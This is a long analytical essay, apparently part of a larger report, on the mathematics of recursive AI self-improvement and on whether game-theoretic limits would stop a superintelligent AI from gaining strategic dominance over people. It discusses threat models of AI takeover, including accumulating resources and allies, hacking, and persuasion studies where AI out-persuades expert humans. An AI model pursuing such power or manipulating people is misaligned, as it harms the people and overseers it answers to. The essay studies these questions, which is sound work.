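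The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 analysis of Good's argument, listed diminishing returns among the "structural obstacles" to an intelligence explosion, meaning obstacles that come from the nature of intelligence and design rather than from events such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. Ramez Naam's calculation is the best-known attempt to show that a structural obstacle exists.

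### Naam's calculation

In 2014 Naam supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because √2 is about 70 per cent of 2. Gwern, who quotes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could copy itself and get an equally intelligent mind with almost no effort.

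The 70 per cent figure also conflicts with Naam's own assumptions. If the team's intelligence is 1, designing an AI of intelligence 2 took 2² = 4 units of effort. That AI is twice as intelligent as the team, so it can supply 8 units, enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8, which is 41 per cent more than its own. Naam replaced the 70 per cent figure in an updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* with gains of 40 per cent, then 19 per cent, then ever smaller amounts. The series levels off at intelligence 4, double that of the first AI.

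Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of designing intelligence grows linearly or almost linearly. But if designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to Nᵏ, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2^(k/(k−1)) times the team's intelligence, so the ceiling depends heavily on k.

| Effort to design a mind of intelligence N | Ceiling, compared with the original team |
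|--|--|
| N³ | 2.8 times |
| N² | 4 times |
| N^1.5 | 8 times |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 times |
| N | No ceiling |

With an exponent of 1.1, each gain is proportionally smaller than the last, but the final mind is still about 2,000 times as intelligent as the team. It is unclear what a unit of intelligence would be. Naam gave no evidence that the exponent is 2 rather than 1.1.

Gwern's more important objection is that Naam holds the hardware fixed. If the AI's hardware doubles with every generation, its intelligence ends up doubling too, even under the N² rule. Gwern adds that Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity, required only that growth end well above the human level, not that it continue for ever.

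The science-fiction author William Hertling had given Naam a different reply, based on growth in computing power. He agreed that an AI would not improve itself within days, because testing takes too long. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to try, each of which takes 12 hours to train and test. Trying them one after another takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Hertling therefore expected a single AI to become a population of fast-running AIs within two decades, even if no copy was cleverer than the first.

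AI developers now test most ideas on small models, many at once. With 100 tests running in parallel, Hertling's round would take five days. His argument for slow improvement is therefore much weaker now, but his argument for large numbers of copies doesn't depend on it.

### Logarithms and roots

Felten put the analogy with chess into a formula on the CITP blog. If design skill rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then dI/dt is proportional to log I. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T log T, so each doubling takes much longer than the last. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithm is natural, going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes about 137 units of time, and going from one million to two million takes about 70,000.

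Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, built a toy model that separates intelligence, I, from accumulated research, R. The AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, so dR/dt = I. Its intelligence depends on what the research has found, so I = f(R). Together these give dR/dt = f(R), where f describes how quickly returns diminish.

If f(x) = x, then dR/dt = R, so research R and intelligence f(R) both grow like eᵗ. If f(x) = x^(1/3), then dR/dt = R^(1/3). Starting from R = 1, this gives R = (1 + 2t/3)^(3/2), and intelligence is its cube root, √(1 + 2t/3). If f(x) = log x, research grows roughly like t log t and intelligence roughly like log t. The table shows how long intelligence takes to rise from 1 to 30 in each case.

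| f(x) | Growth of intelligence | Time to go from 1 to 30 |
|--|--|--|
| x | eᵗ | 3.4 |
| x^(2/3) | (1 + t/3)² | 13 |
| x^(1/3) | √(1 + 2t/3) | About 1,350 |
| log x | Roughly log t | About 370 billion |

Roth concluded that exponential growth is possible only if AI design is one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, and thought this unlikely. Roth's logarithmic case has the same equation as Felten's model, with research in place of intelligence. Intelligence grows like T log T in Felten's model and only like log T in Roth's because they measure it on different scales.

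### When gains multiply

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, objected that f(x) = x, which means that each discovery adds the same fixed amount to the AI's ability, is not a natural upper limit. He found it more natural, and more common in practice, for each trick to raise efficiency by, say, 10 per cent. The AI's ability after R tricks is then 1.1ᴿ. If it starts by finding one trick a month, and its rate of discovery grows in proportion to its ability, then dR/dt = 1.1ᴿ and R reaches infinity after ten and a half months. Roth accepted that multiplicative gains made strong feedback more plausible and admitted not having thought of them.

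When ideas get harder to find, progress can still speed up or it can slow down, depending on whether the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty. If each trick takes 5 per cent more work than the last but makes the AI 10 per cent better at research, each takes about 4.5 per cent less time than the one before. If the first trick takes a month, all the later ones, however many there are, fit into the following 21 months. If each trick instead takes 15 per cent more work than the last, with the same 10 per cent gain, each takes longer than the one before and progress slows.

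Christiano also replied that Roth's AI never acquires more machines. In a standard growth model, output is the product of capital and technology, and people can invest it in both. Suppose half the output pays for computers and half for research. Computers and research then grow together, and the research equation gains an extra factor of R. With f(x) = x^(1/3), it becomes dR/dt = R^(4/3) up to a constant, so R reaches infinity in a finite time. Even in the logarithmic case, dR/dt becomes R log R, and R grows like the exponential of an exponential. Christiano granted that building machines might stretch the process from weeks to years.

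### The economists' condition

Recent models mostly adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets it out, the efficiency of AI software, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 1.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A doubles, the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 2^β.

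With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But suppose AI systems can do all the research as well as people can. The amount of labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every doubling of efficiency adds more research labour than the rising difficulty uses up, so the next doubling takes less time. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years, and the equation has a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general rule that if dI/dt is at least aIᵖ and p is greater than 1, then I reaches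 infinity no later than time I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)).

If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, but a small shortfall makes little practical difference for a long time. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.9, for example, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about 14 years, compared with ten years for exponential growth.

In this model, A is efficiency, so a rise in A means that the same computing power can run more researchers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. The paper treats the result as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer.

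### Thorstad and the lesson of Moore's law

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case that growth of this kind is implausible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that growth would have to keep accelerating for a long period, not just a short burst, until machines exceeded people by orders of magnitude, and that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He recalls a 1960 model that fitted past population growth to a hyperbola and implied an infinite population by 2026, whereas the actual figure is a little over 8 billion.

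Thorstad's main evidence is that research generally gets harder. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. For computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, only by spending far more on research. Naam had also used the chip industry as an example, noting that Intel employs tens of thousands of people and vast numbers of processors to design better processors, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant.

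But in the economists' model, these figures support an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Keeping that pace took an eighteenfold rise in research effort, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts, which corresponds to λ being five times β. Intel's loop didn't accelerate, because people did most of the research and a faster processor did not give Intel proportionally more engineers. If research labour had risen in step with transistor counts, it would easily have offset the rising difficulty. That assumption is doubtful, since new chips also require factories that take years to build, and a transistor count is not a measure of research ability.

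Thorstad's criticism of the arguments for an explosion is more persuasive. Chalmers based his argument on a "proportionality thesis", the thesis that a designer's skill at building intelligent systems always rises in proportion to its intelligence. In support, he noted that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in a working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single comparison from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also fails to separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

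In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. In one scenario, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. This requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom defended the assumption by supposing that AI doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant and that intelligence rose much more slowly than transistor counts. Bostrom's assumption is stronger than necessary, though, because in Jones's equation an explosion can occur even while ideas become harder to find.

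In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that self-improving AI is dangerous, proposed making the dispute quantitative. In *New report*, the post announcing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he suggested that each side write down its curve for the return on investing in better thinking, so that each could say which curves the historical record had already ruled out.

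### The time each generation takes

A continuous equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a developer must finish training a model before it can help design its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research group Forethought published in August 2026, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that this time matters more than the size of each gain.

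Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each generation. It becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is much faster than exponential growth, but if every generation takes a month, A is still finite after any number of months. If A instead grows continuously, following dA/dt = A² with t in months, it reaches infinity after one month.

The paper proves that growth in generations has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in 1985. In his example, computers do the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so all of them finish within four years.

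A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink fast enough that the total time is finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2ᴬ. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 100 years, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving those tools alone soon stops helping. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. The paper therefore predicts that growth will speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth could still be extremely fast before it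 levels off. If automation made research only ten times quicker, each year would bring a decade's progress.

Whether growth would end in a singularity depends on how it behaves at levels that no system has reached, so data from a limited period can at best show whether progress is speeding up now.

### Estimates of the returns to research

If efficiency (A) and research effort (L) both grow at steady rates, then L^λ A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from historical records without knowing λ and β separately. A ratio above 1 means fully automated research would accelerate.

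In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues applied several statistical methods to such records and estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on AI software and concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. These results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different software and both are very uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite both studies for a more limited finding, that better algorithms don't accelerate progress unless something else adds research effort.

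Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve. The last column below shows each growth rate divided by that of research effort, which they assume triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|--|--|--|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
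| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The assumption about effort is also uncertain, because it rests on total staff numbers, which grew two- to threefold a year, and on the worldwide supply of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. If effort only doubled each year, every ratio in the table would be about 60 per cent higher. Companies have published little about how much compute they used to train models after 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute.

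Cunningham and colleagues derive a different test for the present, when people still do much of the research. Using Epoch AI's capability index and taking λ/β to be 1, they find that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

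The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The threshold is just as uncertain. If λ/β were 2.1, as the highest estimate in the table implies, the threshold would be about 7 per cent and Anthropic's figure would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

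### Whether compute holds research back

These calculations assume that more research labour always helps. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models.

Suppose AI multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 while the chips for experiments stay the same. If research effort equals √(labour × compute), effort rises about 32-fold, and acceleration requires λ/2, rather than λ, to exceed β. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, effort stops rising once all the chips are in use.

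In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to reality by examining how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed. In one version of their model, labour could easily replace compute. In a second version, which accounted for experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow, labour could hardly replace compute at all. The study doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only four companies and the two versions give opposite answers. To learn more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

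Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. The table's lower figure for small models reflects work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many past improvements helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement helps only while a company has enough training compute to exploit it. If compute then stopped growing, even a very capable automated researcher would soon run out of ways to raise capability. Data could also be a constraint, since better data has driven much of the recent progress in pretraining.

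A bottleneck can also appear when AI improves only some parts of the work. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can help with the remaining parts. For instance, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

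They also consider that the acceleration might stay narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, including optimising algorithms, but improve less at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. Self-improvement could then be very fast inside AI companies but have only a modest effect outside them.

### How well AI systems do AI research

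Choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable when compute is scarce, and the evidence that AI systems can do this well is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with human ones. But in 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra reported on four attempts at autonomous research by AI systems, and found weaknesses both in judging which ideas were worth pursuing and in carrying them out.

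AI companies' own figures suggest that their systems are becoming more useful in research, but it is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code may not mean more progress. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the company finds the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure how much they discovered.

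The equations depend on how much faster a whole research programme moves when its AI systems improve, and none of these figures measures that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies measure this by giving some teams more capable models than others and comparing their progress.

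## Does the difficulty of predicting rivals limit strategic dominance?

An AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would still have to act among governments, companies and other AI systems that react to its moves. Game theorists have proved that stable strategies in such contests can be very hard to compute, and that even perfectly rational players may never learn to predict one another. Some computer scientists argue, for different reasons, that superhuman intelligence would add little to long-range strategy, so people with good AI tools could compete with such an AI.

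### Games with a safe strategy

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option having a probability of one third. A player who had to announce a choice in advance would always lose, but Roughgarden explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) that a player can announce the equilibrium probabilities without being put at a disadvantage.

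Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In any such game, let Aᵢⱼ be Alice's payoff when she chooses option i and Bob chooses option j. Alice looks for the probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on that make v as large as possible, subject to

Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ v for every j.

This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The solution guarantees Alice an average payoff of at least v against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so someone who picks each move by rolling a die will break even, on average, against a superintelligence.

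The guarantee holds only if both sides keep to the rules, including choosing at the same time. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins every round by using a very fast camera to see what the person is about to play before choosing its own move.

### Why equilibria are hard to find in general

Most real conflicts are not zero-sum, since two countries can both lose from a war and both gain from trade. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

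Theorists measure the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. These problems can be pictured as a search through a huge network of points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. A short program computes where any point's arrows go. The search starts at a point with an arrow out but none in. The path from there can't revisit a point, because that point would need an extra arrow leading in, so the path must end somewhere. The task is to find an end, or the start of some other path. If each point has a 100-bit name, the path could be 10³⁰ steps long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

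PPAD contains the search problems that translate into this one, and its hardest members are called PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four players. Two teams independently extended the result to three players, as Chen, Deng and Teng recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two players.

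Finding an equilibrium is probably not NP-hard, because one always exists. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes the problem as being as close to NP-complete as a problem with a guaranteed solution can be. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast methods, though Roughgarden reports proofs that they lack them if some strong cryptographic assumptions hold.

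### Settling for a rough equilibrium

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. A very simple procedure achieves ε = 1/2 in any two-player game:

1. Pick any option for Alice.
2. Find Bob's best response to it.
3. Find Alice's best response to Bob's choice.
4. Let Alice toss a coin between her two options, while Bob keeps his.

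Alice and Bob each play their best response half the time. Each could gain at most 1 the rest of the time, so neither could gain more than 1/2 on average.

Improving on this has been slow. A method that reached about 0.339 remained the best for fifteen years, until another reached 1/3. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the figure to about 0.3095 with a method that OpenAI's Codex helped to design. The guarantee is still loose, since a player who switches strategies might gain almost a third of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes.

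For any fixed ε, a slower method searches through strategies that mix only a few options. The number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the number of options, and the exponent rises steeply as ε shrinks. Even without that rise, 1,000 options would take about 10³⁰ steps. Aviad Rubinstein showed that no method is much faster for small enough ε, assuming a PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

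Adding players makes the problem harder. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show under the same assumption that for every ε below 1, there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method can find an ε-approximate equilibrium. An ε of 1 guarantees nothing. AI systems refuted the original hypothesis in October, but Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version already allows for savings as large as those in the refutations.

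AI systems are now helping to find such limits. For *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), Golowich asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to either speed up the slow method or prove it optimal. The model produced a proof of hardness for very small ε, and Golowich described the human contribution as that of a cheerleader and cleaner.

### Matching pennies with private prizes

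Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, set aside computational limits and asked what perfectly rational players can learn about each other. Their example is matching pennies. Players A and B each turn a coin heads or tails up at the same moment. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If every win is worth one dollar and both players know it, each should choose heads half the time. Neither can predict the other's next choice, but each knows the other's probabilities.

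Now suppose that the prizes are snacks and that neither player knows how much the other likes them. For B, losing is worth −1, winning with heads is worth 1 and winning with tails is worth 1.02. If B expects A to play heads with probability p, B's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from heads and 2.02p − 1 from tails. These are equal only when p is 2/4.02, or about 0.49751. B should always play heads if p is 0.4975 and always play tails if p is 0.4976.

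B will therefore randomise only if B's forecast equals one exact number. The forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the earlier rounds, so in any given round B has finitely many possible forecasts. B's liking for each snack could be any number in some range, so the chance of an exact match is zero. The same is true of A. If both care only about the current round, each always has a definite choice, which a good predictor would know. But if B predicts that A will play heads, B will play tails, and if A predicts that, A will play tails too. The same problem arises for any pair of definite choices, so in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

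Foster and Young's theorem extends the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from the moves they see. It covers games whose payoffs differ by small, private, random amounts from those of a two-player zero-sum game in which both players randomize over all their options in every equilibrium. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play does not come close to equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states in its published abstract that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which may be a small fraction.

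The theorem concerns players of equal ability, which people and a superintelligence would not be. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict their opponents if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies those opponents actually use. This condition is hard to meet when both players are optimising against each other. A superintelligence that had studied a great deal of human behaviour might meet it fairly easily when dealing with people, because people have habits, but people would struggle to meet it when predicting the superintelligence.

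### Winning without an equilibrium

To beat a particular opponent, a player needs only a good response to what that opponent does. Li and Li note that finding one requires no more than comparing the payoffs of the available options. With 1,000 options on each side, this takes about a million multiplications. If someone plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, a rival who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the rounds and loses 30 per cent. The rival has to discover the bias but can then exploit it without solving the game.

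The hardness results also apply equally to both sides. If neither can compute an equilibrium, the one with the better approximation usually has the advantage, as with two imperfect chess programs. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) discusses a conjecture that no learning process with efficiently computable steps reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. If the conjecture is true, a superintelligence could expect its opponents to be away from equilibrium in some games, where they may make mistakes it can exploit.

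Simple rules can protect the weaker player, though. Under one such rule, exponential weights, the player gives every option a weight and chooses each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is what that option would have earned and η sets the speed of learning. The player's regret is how much more per round, on average, the best single option would have earned if played throughout. With payoffs between −1 and 1, about 1,400 rounds are enough to bring expected regret below 0.1 for 1,000 options, and about 2,800 rounds are enough for a million.

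This guarantee holds against every opponent, however intelligent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player soon earns almost as much as an equilibrium strategy would guarantee. But the player needs many rounds of the same game and must learn how the other options would have done. A government can use such a rule to set the pattern of its border patrols, but not to learn how to win a war, because it can't fight 1,400 wars.

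If all the players use rules like this, their combined play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would have done better on average with one fixed option. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, and players reach it quickly in many kinds of games. Stronger versions can still be difficult to reach when a game has many moves. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium of one stronger type is no harder than the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and that finding one that uses few combinations of plans is as hard as any problem in that class.

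### Poker and Diplomacy

Poker poses these difficulties in practice, because players hide their cards and bluff. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It was so close to equilibrium that an opponent could not expect to profit noticeably against it in a lifetime of play. The game is enormous, but it is zero-sum, so the theory implies that there is a fast method for finding an equilibrium.

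In six-player poker, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player will at least break even on average. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, still beat leading professionals over 10,000 hands in 2019. It had trained for eight days on a single server by playing against copies of itself. Nobody knows how far its strategy was from equilibrium. It won by making fewer costly mistakes than its opponents, without adjusting to their habits.

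In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then all move their armies at once, and they may break their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. It averaged about 26 per cent of the points in a game, while its opponents averaged about 12 per cent. This was a large advantage but far from dominance. Language models were much weaker in 2022 than they are today.

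Cicero depended on records of human games. An earlier Meta program that had learned entirely by playing itself did badly among players that followed human conventions. Part of the reason is that a game can have many equilibria, and a player's strategy from one equilibrium is useful only if the others are playing the same equilibrium. Roughgarden gives the example of two friends trying to meet at a street corner in Manhattan. Every corner is an equilibrium, and neither friend can work out from the payoffs which one the other will choose.

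### The human chief executive with AI engineers

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a more practical argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, but they expect people to have AI tools too. They imagine a contest between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

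Barak and Edelman distinguish tasks by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. They think superior intelligence helps greatly with short-term tasks like designing the bridge. Over longer periods, they argue, so many people and organisations interact that, as in a chaotic system like the weather, even the best possible forecast eventually becomes no better than a rule of thumb, and extra intelligence can't improve it. They conclude that an AI pursuing long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people aided by AI systems with only short-term goals.

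They make a similar argument about training. If every action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at a 500-step plan will succeed, so a system that learns only from final outcomes has little to learn from. They wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training language models, and the length of the tasks these models can complete has grown rapidly, though it is still much shorter than a ten-year strategy.

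Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for military service. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

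That doesn't follow if leaders need several different qualities. Suppose success depended equally on sixteen independent traits, one of them cognitive ability, and companies chose the top 0.1 per cent of people by their total. Those people would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, almost exactly what the chief executives scored. Yet someone ten standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability and average in everything else would be in the top 1 per cent overall. The Swedish scores therefore can't show that returns to intelligence fade above the human range. They do suggest that other qualities matter a great deal, and an AI might lack some of them, such as a reputation that makes people willing to trust it.

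A planner can also cope with an unpredictable future by revising the plan. If an unforeseeable shock has a 20 per cent chance each year of wrecking any fixed plan, only about 11 per cent of fixed ten-year plans will survive, whoever made them. A planner does not need a ten-year forecast if it gathers money, skills and allies that are useful in most circumstances and reacts quickly to each shock. Human leaders with AI advisers can do the same, but they may react more slowly, since insisting on understanding every recommendation delays the firm. They could avoid that delay by approving everything, but they would then have little control over the firm's decisions.

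An AI does not need an elaborate long-term plan to become powerful if it is much better at short-term tasks such as breaking into computers or designing chips. Barak and Edelman answer that defenders can use the same tools, for instance to prove mathematically that important software is secure. The outcome would then depend on whether the tools help attackers more than defenders, and on which side has better ones. Other critics doubt that training on short-term tasks would reliably produce AI systems with only short-term goals.

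### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting contests test part of Barak and Edelman's claim, because the questions concern politics, business and other matters in which many people interact. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each season.

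| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|--|--|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the bots did. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, but individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer rankings.

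Other comparisons also suggest that AI systems are close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people chosen for their excellent records. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, and AFP reported in October that they had finished first and second. De Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close.

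If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, bots should catch up with them and then stop improving; otherwise, bots should soon pull clearly ahead. We can't tell which is happening from the two most recent seasons, because the bots' gain between them was also too small to distinguish from chance. Results on questions that resolve within a few months also provide little evidence about ten-year strategy, and these contests don't measure a strategist's ability to change events.

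### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI would be exceptionally good at manipulating people. They compared manipulation to talking a dog out of a bone, which isn't much easier for a more intelligent person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

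| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's extra shift, in points |
|--|--|--|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for charity.

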